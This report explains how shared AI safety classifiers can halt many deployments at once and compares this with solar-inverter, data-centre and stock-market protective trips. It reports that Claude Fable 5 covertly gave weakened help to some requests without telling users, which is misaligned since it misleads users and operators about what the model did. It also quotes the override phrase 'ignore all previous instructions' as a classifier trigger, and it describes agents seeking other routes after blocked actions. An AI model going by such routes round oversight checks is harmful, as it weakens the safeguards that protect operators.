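# Shared safety classifiers and simultaneous stops across independent AI deployments

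## How separate AI systems come to stop on the same input

Many AI products work behind a safety classifier, a program (usually a smaller model) that scores inputs or outputs for danger and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Unrelated companies often rely on the same classifier, so one input can stop all of their products at once. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a data sheet for a tube that measures toxic gas in factories. On the same morning, a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, download the sheet for a thousand different purchasing departments. Each company sends the text to the same classifier before its agent can continue. The sheet is harmless, but it mentions poisons and lethal concentrations, so the classifier returns a high score for violence and all thousand agents halt within minutes, even though none of the companies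 changed anything.

A deployment is one AI product or agent system that one operator runs, even if the model behind it belongs to someone else. A trip occurs when a safeguard fires and causes a request to be refused, rerouted or halted. A false trip is a trip on a harmless input. A simultaneous trip is a group of trips in many deployments that occur within a short time and from one cause. A common cause is a shared component, or shared training, that makes separate safeguards fire or fail together.

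The thousand agents are hypothetical, but a developer has reported a filter blocking a routine request in a single deployment that was still in testing. In June 2026, dw-eastwind (2026) wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, had blocked a product search for a gas detection tube.

### From score to stop

With OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, the operator sends in a text or an image. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as violence or self-harm, and a yes-or-no field called "flagged". The operator's own software then refuses the request, passes it to a human reviewer, records it or lets it through. An operator can also choose a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as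 signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block.

The service checks what an agent's tools return as well as what users type, so a downloaded page can also trigger the filter. JDA (2026) described the same problem on Microsoft's platform in February 2026. Search results that an agent had retrieved for professional work kept setting off the filter, and rewriting the agent's own instructions in clinical language helped only partly.

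How much a classifier stops depends on the threshold. In the forum thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer of a support bot in Brazil describes a customer who wrote in Portuguese that the time clock had not registered some employees. OpenAI's service flagged the message with a violence score of 35.60%, most likely because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means "to beat". The developer had been blocking every flagged message and switched to blocking only those that scored above 50%. That rule lets the time-clock message through, but it would also let through a real threat that scored 40%.

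Any classifier that stops inputs scoring above a threshold has a trade-off between catching harmful inputs and allowing harmless ones. Lowering the threshold can only add to the inputs stopped, so the shares of harmful and harmless inputs stopped each rise or stay the same. To catch more harmful inputs without stopping more harmless ones, an operator needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

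Developers have formal rules for choosing a classifier's threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) picks the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of harmful inputs caught) plus specificity (the share of harmless inputs let through) minus one. It also describes a stricter rule, which picks the most permissive threshold that still misses no harmful example in the test data. The Youden index weights the two error rates equally, although harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones in most products. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, counts PolyGuard-8B among the better balanced on user prompts, with 9.58% of harmful prompts missed and 9.11% of harmless ones flagged. In a stream of 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, those rates would mean about 90 correct trips and about 900 false ones. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than a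 benchmark that includes disguised attacks, but the example shows why false trips are routine.

A safety classifier's false trips often come from words taken out of context. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists "charge", "punish" and "burn it down" among the expressions that misled its classifier, and reports that an opening such as "ignore all previous instructions" caused a flag whatever followed it. Some of the apparent false trips were matters of opinion, such as a flagged prompt about covert poisoning that the benchmark's labellers considered safe, so any false-trip rate depends partly on who did the labelling.

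### What separate deployments share

False positives can coincide across AI systems when operators use the same moderation service, consult the same blocklist, or use separately built classifiers with similar training. If each operator's classifier had its own quirks, false positives would be scattered across products and days.

The most direct cause is a shared moderation service. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, one filtering system covers all the models that Azure sells directly, except audio models. Rehman (2025) started a support thread after the filter blocked valid customer data, and a Microsoft moderator explained there that all deployments use the same medium-severity threshold by default. Operators can adjust the threshold, but a full override needs Microsoft's approval. Operators that choose another company's language model may still depend on Microsoft's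 classifier. The product agentgateway routes AI traffic, and its manual, *Azure AI Content Safety*, explains how to place the classifier in front of any model, including one that runs at Amazon, at Google or on a company's own machines.

Two operators that share a classifier can still respond differently to the same score of 0.4. In practice, the more operators keep the default settings, the less their responses differ. The freedom to choose a response also gives operators little protection against a change in the classifier itself. OpenAI intends to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration. A provider can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of systems first and expanding the release only if nothing goes wrong.

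Neither company reports how many deployments use its service, which is the figure that would matter most here. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment on a scale where 1 is perfect, but not the number of users. Every product that relies on the model shares its weakness in the less accurate categories.

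A blocklist is a list of addresses, words or file fingerprints that systems refuse on a match. Matches aren't scored, so an operator has no threshold to adjust, and a wrong entry has the same effect everywhere. The largest public example is Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites. Google (2017) named Chrome, Firefox and Safari as browsers that use it by default, along with app developers such as Snapchat. Thurrott's *Google is Adding Real-Time Threat Protection to Chrome* quotes Google as claiming that Safe Browsing reaches more than 5 billion devices. Those are mostly people's phones and computers, and the number of AI agents that use the list when browsing is unknown.

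Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* describes a central check, called Aura in OpenAI's code, that uses a list meant for agents to decide whether the company's browsing tools may open a site. A block overrides allow rules set by a customer's administrators, and the customer's software stores the verdict for 24 hours. OpenAI has not explained how sites get onto the list, so the article relies heavily on network traffic and one blocked publisher's experience. OpenAI also has not published how many organisations the check affects.

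Similar training is harder to trace, because nothing links the deployments while they run. Developers of guard models draw on the same public collections of labelled prompts. One is WildGuardMix, which appears in the name of LR-Guard-wildguardmix, a guard model from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). There seems to be no public count of deployed classifiers trained on it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Shared training data reliably made the outcomes more alike. Building on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results depending on the adaptation method.

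Refusals by general-purpose models overlap too. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look alarming. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. These percentages overstate the connection because both models refused a large share of the prompts. GPT-4.5 refused more than half, which, given the two overlaps, implies that Claude refused at least 43%. At those rates, the models would often have refused the same prompts even if their refusals were unrelated. Both models are also from 2025.

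In late 2026, users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools complained that they were blocked when they tried to reverse-engineer devices and software, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. An OpenAI engineer called his company's blocks largely accidental. The case is suggestive at best, because nobody has shown that the two companies' safeguards blocked the same inputs, and similar policies could explain the resemblance as well as similar training could.

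AI systems bought from different companies may be less independent than they seem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated financial market, highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than weaker models from the same company. The experiment concerned trading errors, so the result may not hold for refusals.

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm or closely related ones. Researchers disagree about whether it is bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that its dangers are smaller than critics have supposed, but its examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, not safety filters.

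### Fuses, breakers and levels of stopping

House wiring shows how a stop can stay small. When a toaster short-circuits, the kitchen fuse cuts power to the kitchen. The main breaker, which would cut power to the whole house, does not trip because it tolerates more current or waits longer. Engineers call this selectivity, meaning that only the safeguard nearest the fault acts, so as little as possible stops. It depends on graded triggers, which are safeguards arranged in levels so that the wider stop is used only if the narrower one is not enough.

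For AI, a stop can occur at the level of one action, one task, one agent, one operator or the ecosystem, meaning all deployments together. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has stops at the lower levels. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a blocked action does not run, but the agent can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. A single false block therefore stops one command, while a run of them takes up some of the user's time.

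These small interruptions are fairly common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, but doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. In the same announcement, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 2026, so many organisations' coding agents now share the same classifier.

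An operator can withdraw one misbehaving agent while its others keep working, and a provider can act against a whole operator. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse by an Azure OpenAI customer, it notifies the customer by email, normally gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if that fails. There appears to be no switch for stopping the whole ecosystem. The closest thing is a provider's control over its own service. For example, Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its servers, so that new sessions start in manual mode and agents ask before most actions.

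Level-skipping is a jump from normal operation to a wide stop before the intermediate levels have had a chance to act. A small example, involving one platform and one account, occurred on October 17, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, a tool based on Claude was reading Instagram pages at about four times the normal rate through the account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group. Meta's security system took this for bot traffic and suspended the entire account for about 90 minutes during a day of nationwide demonstrations. Slowing the tool down would have been the narrower step, but Meta did not mention trying this in its explanation.

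The thousand purchasing agents skip levels in a less obvious way. Each company's safeguard worked as a kitchen fuse should and stopped only one task. But together the stops covered the whole ecosystem, and nobody decided on that or had the chance to try a narrower stop first. Similarly, a voltage surge on the street could blow the kitchen fuse in every house. Good selectivity inside each house doesn't prevent this, because the surge reaches all the fuses together.

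### Correct trips, false trips and broken safeguards

A thousand halted agents look the same to customers whatever the reason. If the document contained hidden instructions to steal passwords, the halt was a correct simultaneous trip. The shared classifier protected a thousand companies, and restarting the agents would be a mistake. If the document was the data sheet, the halt was a false simultaneous trip, and the remedy is to correct the score, the threshold or the list entry.

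The classifier may also never have judged the document. When a safeguard breaks, it can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, blocking everything. Failing closed stops every deployment that depends on the safeguard, whatever the input. Failing open leaves the agents running but removes the safeguard's protection from all of them at once, which customers may not notice.

Providers handle safety classifier failures differently. If Azure's filter is down, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and attaches an error message. Claude Code denies an action if its classifier has produced no verdict. OpenAI's moderation service returns an error and leaves the decision to the operator, but OpenAI's sample code halts on that error, so an operator who copies it gets a deployment that stops when the service fails, perhaps without having thought about it. On October 27, 2026, Cloudflare's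 *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in the unsafe-topic detection that Cloudflare provides for its customers' AI applications, but did not specify whether requests were getting through.

Operators can often tell whether a safeguard has broken or has been triggered by an input, because the error messages differ and a plainly harmless test sentence will fail only if the safeguard is broken or badly miscalibrated. To tell whether the safeguard was right to trigger, someone has to read the input. Neither check shows whether other companies' systems have also stopped.

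No known public account describes a shared classifier halting AI agents across the whole ecosystem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, warns that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure and that separately developed models may have the same weaknesses, but it presents this as a risk rather than something that has occurred. The existing evidence covers parts of the mechanism and includes complaints from single operators, documentation of safeguards that one company places in front of all its customers, such as the classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and experiments on how much separately built filters agree. Power grids and stock markets have a longer history of protective trips. For AI, there is no count of the deployments behind each shared safeguard, so any calculation of the odds rests partly on assumption. There are also no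 records that would let someone match trips at different operators by time and input. Without this information, a real simultaneous trip could be mistaken for many unrelated support issues.

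## Protective trips in power grids and stock markets: German solar inverters and 24 August 2015

Germany once gave its small solar plants a frequency-based safety setting that became a risk to the European grid as the number of plants grew. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, normally completing 50 cycles a second in Europe (50 hertz, or Hz), and at any moment the frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland. It rises when power stations feed in more electricity than people use and falls when they feed in less. Grid operators keep capacity in reserve to bring it back to 50 Hz.

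### The 50.2 hertz problem

A solar plant feeds the grid through an inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements from 2005 and 2006 that plants on the low-voltage network, including solar plants, switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a single plant, because a high frequency means surplus power and disconnecting a plant reduces the surplus. Solar power was also negligible at the time, so disconnecting all the plants at once would hardly have affected the grid.

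By 2011, the simultaneous shutdown of German solar inverters had become a serious risk to the grid. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, cites an Ecofys study which found that about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity would shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz while the sun was shining. That is as much as 9 to 13 large power stations produce, and the reserve for the whole European grid could make up for at most 3 GW. The ministry describes this as a danger under unfavourable conditions, not as something that had happened.

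A simplified example shows why the single threshold was the problem. If a surplus of 2 GW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 Hz and all 9 GW of solar disconnects, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve, and the frequency falls sharply. If the same plants were split into ten groups of 0.9 GW, each with a slightly higher threshold than the one before, the first two groups would remove 1.8 GW and the frequency would keep rising slowly. The third would bring the total to 2.7 GW, leaving a shortage of only 0.7 GW. The frequency would stop rising, the reserve would cover the gap, and the other seven groups would stay connected.

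If a total capacity C is split into n equal groups, the shortage can't exceed one group's capacity, C/n. To keep the shortage within a reserve R, n must be at least C/R, which is three here. This assumes that each group has time to act before the frequency reaches the next threshold and that nothing else on the grid changes, so a real design needs more groups.

The German retrofit followed this principle. An ordinance that took effect in July 2012 covered existing solar plants, and ECOLEX's *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012) gives the cut-off as those commissioned before January 1, 2012. A municipal utility's technical sheet, Stadtwerke Flensburg's *Technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), explains that the inverters were to switch off at different frequencies instead of all at 50.2 Hz, and that network operators had three years to ensure this.

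Inverters can also respond gradually. In Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, the grid expert Bernd Engel describes inverters that continuously reduce their output when the frequency gets too high, so the grid doesn't lose a large block of power at any one frequency. The effect resembles staggering with a very large number of groups.

Changing a setting in so many devices was slow and fairly expensive. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that the solar retrofit would cost 65 to 175 million euros, but did not estimate what network operators and inverter manufacturers would spend on managing it. By August 2014 Germany had retrofitted 200,000 installations, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). About 90,000 mid-sized plants were due to be finished that May, but the work needed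 network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers to cooperate, and it fell behind. The government exempted plants of 10 kilowatts or less, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce the solar capacity that disconnects at once, since the grid can tolerate a small amount on the old setting.

The ministry's page also describes a similar problem when the frequency is too low. If it fell to 49.5 Hz, wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off automatically. This is worse than the solar case in one respect, because the grid is already short of power at 49.5 Hz and every disconnection adds to the shortage, whereas the first solar plants to disconnect at 50.2 Hz help bring the frequency back down. The government adopted an amendment in December 2014 requiring the operators of about 21,000 such facilities to change their settings too.

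### Data centres in Northern Virginia

Large consumers of electricity can cause the same trouble as generators. On July 10, 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) disconnected from the grid at almost the same time after a fault on one power line. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* places the event in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The most detailed account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

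The fault began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Many line faults clear by themselves, so the line's equipment was set to reconnect automatically, with three attempts at each end. This fault was permanent, so these attempts led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's protection cleared all six correctly.

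When the voltage dips like that, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply switches the load to batteries. Most battery systems return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, typically within milliseconds. But some of the data centres also counted the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, the site moved to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. On July 10 the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. Around 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at that moment and did not come back for hours.

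Engineers normally want a graded trigger like this counter, which responds briefly to one dip and lastingly only if the dips continue. It worked as intended inside each building but failed for the region because many sites had similar counters counting the same dips, and the line's reconnection sequence produced three dips well within the minute.

The grid coped easily that time. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, compared with the North American norm of 60, and voltage peaked at 7% above normal before operators brought it down. NERC was concerned that the block of load would grow, and it has. In February 2025 a similar event removed about 1,500 MW according to PJM, the regional grid operator, or 1.8 GW according to NERC's chief engineer. On July 22, 2026, PJM lost about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history.

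The July 2026 event happened in two stages. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 MW of load, and this sudden loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. (The two figures add up to somewhat more than the net loss that PJM gives.) The second group was therefore reacting to the effects of the first group's safeguards, and only indirectly to the line fault. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

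In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but writes in his own name, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Engineers chose sensitive thresholds because switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers costs a lot. Companies then copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, and sites with the same design tripped together. Nobody had coordinated the devices with each other or with the utility's reconnection practice. He adds that nothing looks wrong in a data centre's own event log after such an event, which helps explain why the industry took so long to treat it as a problem.

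NERC has so far required less than the size of these events might suggest. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions". These include planners collecting data centres' protection settings and studying how much load could vanish in one event, and grid companies installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says that companies "must implement" these actions, but the alert only requires them to acknowledge it and report back by August 3, and it rules out penalties for failing to act. The alert went to grid companies rather than data centres, because data centres were not registered with NERC and its standards did not apply to them.

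On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

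Ride-through means that a site stays connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expected NERC's first set to leave out minimum ride-through requirements and expected those to follow in 2027. PJM's own proposal includes them. According to PJM (2026), the proposed rules would apply from January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. Texas has had ride-through rules since August 2026.

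Under the German remedy, devices still disconnect, but at staggered times. Ride-through instead makes every device more tolerant, so that a routine fault trips none of them. The disadvantage for the data centre is that the disturbance reaches further into the building before the batteries take over. Savalia concedes that some existing equipment can't ride through faults.

### Trading pauses on August 24, 2015

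Stock exchanges also have safeguards at more than one level. Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Another mechanism, called limit-up/limit-down, applies to single securities. It sets a band around a reference price, normally an average of recent trades. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes.

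The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, approved limit-up/limit-down and the revised market-wide halts on May 31, 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Limit-up/limit-down, which applies to single securities, was a response to the "flash crash" of 2010. In principle, a disorderly price in one stock would now halt trading only in that stock.

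Before the New York market opened on Monday, August 24, 2015, global share prices had already fallen 3% to 5% and selling pressure was heavy, according to *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) by BlackRock, a large fund manager. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 had fallen to its limit, 5% below Friday's close. A contract at its limit can't trade any lower, so traders had lost one of their best indications of share values before the 9:30 opening.

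Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the shares in the basket, which pushes the prices back together. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade it.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because the exchange has safeguards that hold back a stock when selling is extreme. Without prices for those securities, the funds' own prices fell fast, which set off 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* summarises the SEC's findings.

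Suppose a fund's basket was worth $100 on Friday. Half of the basket has opened and is down 5%, to $47.50. The other half has not opened. If that half is also down 5%, the fund is worth $95. But a trader who fears that the unopened half could be down 20% will value it at $40 and offer no more than $87.50 for the fund. The fund then sells for about 8% less than its likely value, although nothing is wrong with it, and a quick fall to that price can trigger a pause in the fund's own trading. A pause in a share that has already opened has the same effect, because it removes a current price that the trader needs.

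The figures fit this account. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, then SEC chair Mary Jo White said that many of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, some of which sold at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Another commissioner cited an estimate that these products accounted for about 85% of all halts that day. In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, an SEC official put the share at more than 80%. That article gives 1,278 as the number of securities, but it is the number of halts, and one security can halt several times in a morning.

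Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, though. The SEC's report also noted extreme swings in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. All the shares in that index are listed on Nasdaq, so the delayed openings in New York did not affect them directly.

A flaw in the pause mechanism also contributed. When a security had no trade in the opening auction, the exchanges took the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as its first reference price. In a panic those can be far apart. If the best bid for the $95 fund was $60 and the best offer $100, the reference price became $80. A reasonable trade at $95 was then almost 19% above the reference, so the mechanism treated a return to a fair price as a disorderly move. The exchanges' later analysis, which the SEC has published, found that most of the halts occurred in securities without an opening-auction trade and that the midpoint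 had often produced a skewed reference.

The market-wide halt never triggered, because the S&P 500 was down only a little over 5% at its lowest, short of the 7% needed. The delayed openings may have kept the index from falling further, since it uses each share's last available price, which was Friday's for any share that had not yet opened. If so, the narrower safeguards made the index understate the fall that the market-wide halt was meant to respond to.

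Regulators and exchanges kept the system of trading pauses but changed some of its rules. Amendment 10 to the limit-up/limit-down plan, in effect since July 18, 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price when a security has no opening trade. The exchanges also had different procedures for halting and reopening trading. Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a law firm's summary of the SEC note, lists these differences among the matters that SEC staff examined. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that they worsened the problems on August 24 and that the exchanges agreed to align their rules. Both changes are meant to reduce false or needless pauses, but a fund's price still depends on the prices of the shares it holds.

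### What carries over to AI classifiers

In all these cases, the people who chose the settings had good reasons, but no single operator could see how much would stop at once. German engineers could estimate that total because they knew roughly how much solar capacity had the 50.2 Hz setting. Nobody outside the AI providers can make the equivalent estimate for AI.

The largest difference is in what the safeguards measure. Every inverter in Germany measured the same grid frequency, so a single deviation was bound to reach them all. AI deployments that share a classifier send it different texts. A purchasing agent and a medical chatbot may use it all year without ever sending it the same sentence, so most false trips will stay isolated. Many deployments will trip at once only if the same text reaches them all, like the data sheet for the gas detector tube, or if the classifier itself changes.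 A faulty update is the closer parallel to the 50.2 Hz problem, since it can shift the scores of every text from every deployment.

Feedback is also weaker between AI deployments. The data centres that left the grid in 2026 changed the voltage for those that remained, whereas a refused request does not alter the text that other deployments are reading. Feedback could still matter where agents depend on each other's work, much as the funds depended on prices from shares that were not trading. An agent waiting for an answer from another company's halted agent may have to stop as well, even if its own classifier found nothing wrong.

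The lack of feedback also limits how much staggered thresholds could help AI deployments. On the grid, the first group of inverters to disconnect lowers the frequency, so the next group can stay connected, but a classifier's score for a harmless document stays the same no matter how many agents have already halted over it.

The three-block limit in Claude Code's auto mode is directly comparable to the data-centre counters. It is a reasonable rule for one session. But if a bad update made the shared classifier block ordinary commands, sessions at many companies would reach their third block at about the same time, and each would then need someone to attend to it. No one has reported this happening. The Virginia operators had not expected their counters to act together, and the load there stayed off for hours because people had to reconnect it site by site.

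## The classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public. A new set of safety classifiers checked every customer's requests. According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had already used this form of rerouting in February. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests and estimated that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

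Anthropic was cautious because of what the model can do without these safeguards. With some of them lifted, the model is called Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restricts it to selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the new model could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps with gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore diverted most requests about biology and chemistry and planned to narrow the restriction later.

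A fourth restriction covered work that could help build competing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with deliberately weakened help and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it apologised and made the restriction visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's statement to developers, in which it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The change still helped operators, because if a classifier trip looks like a mediocre answer, nobody can tell that it happened, let alone that it happened to several companies at once.

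### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, switch to another model automatically when a request is blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the app reruns the request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Doing so may send the conversation back to Opus, because the flagged text is still in it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

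The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document can also set them off, as it can with OpenAI's moderation service.

Companies that build products on Fable 5 connect their software to the model through an API. A flagged API request comes back as a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the reply has the status code 200, which normally means success, and a "stop_reason" field containing "refusal". Another field usually gives the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acted before the model had written anything, the reply contains no text.

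The guide points out that monitoring software that counts error codes never registers these refusals. All of a company's agents could stop on the same document while its dashboard showed no errors. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and successful fallbacks separately and to set an alert for the gap between them.

A developer sets up a fallback by naming up to three other models in the request, which the API tries in order. In June this worked on Anthropic's own API and on its platform at Amazon Web Services, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers on those three services had to make their own software retry the request, and Anthropic supplied code for this in several programming languages. Even with the same classifier, one flagged document could therefore lead to an answer from Opus at one company, a paused conversation at another and an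 empty reply at a third, depending on each company's setup.

### An average of under 5%

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that the company had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". The 5% figure is an average, and it stayed low because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

Suppose 1,000 deployments have equal traffic and 40 of them serve biologists. If the classifiers divert every session in those 40 and none elsewhere, the average diversion rate is 4%. The average is also 4% if they divert one session in 25 at random across all deployments. A biology company would hardly notice the random diversions, but in the concentrated case none of the 40 deployments would ever get an answer from Fable 5. If two sessions are picked at random from a randomly chosen deployment, the chance that both fall back is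 4% in the concentrated case and 0.16% in the random one.

In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) report entering 500 health questions from a public collection into Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. Of these, 243 (48.6%) fell back to Opus 4.8. The rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease. Questions containing the word "survive" fell back 95% of the time, but none of the questions about treatment did. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison, and it answered about 90% of the questions that had fallen back.

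This result is consistent with Anthropic's average. If each health question were its own session, health questions alone would produce a 5% average if they made up about a tenth of all sessions, and their real share was presumably smaller. But two unrelated companies offering health advice through Fable 5 would have lost it on largely the same questions, those about cancer and survival. The study covered only the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, not a random sample, and the researchers entered each question only once, so they did not test whether a second account would get the same result.

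The launch did not stop any product already running. A hospital chatbot on Opus 4.8 worked as before, and if its operator moved it to Fable 5 with a fallback, most of its flagged questions still went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers kept a whole field from getting an improvement, which is much milder than stopping a thousand agents mid-task.

### What independent evaluators found

Organisations that test AI models ran into the classifiers immediately, because they send the same difficult questions to every new model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares their experiences. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Vals AI reported that the model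 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. ARC Prize, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations for a different reason. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

Vals AI's scores show that refusals can greatly lower a model's score on one benchmark while barely changing its average. Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, then recalculated the scores, counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference of about 38 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names three other benchmarks that the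 refusals mainly affected, one of which tests command-line work.

On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Anyone who ran it on Fable 5 was in effect testing Opus 4.8, or would have recorded a failure on every task if they had no fallback. This is the closest thing in the Fable 5 case to separate organisations being stopped on the same inputs, since every organisation that uses the benchmark sends the same text. It is still an inference from the 100% rate, because the evaluators have not compared their logs task by task. They also ran their tests on their own schedules.

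The evaluators also had trouble telling which model they had tested. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. A company that reads only the answers could miss the switch.

### Harmless first messages

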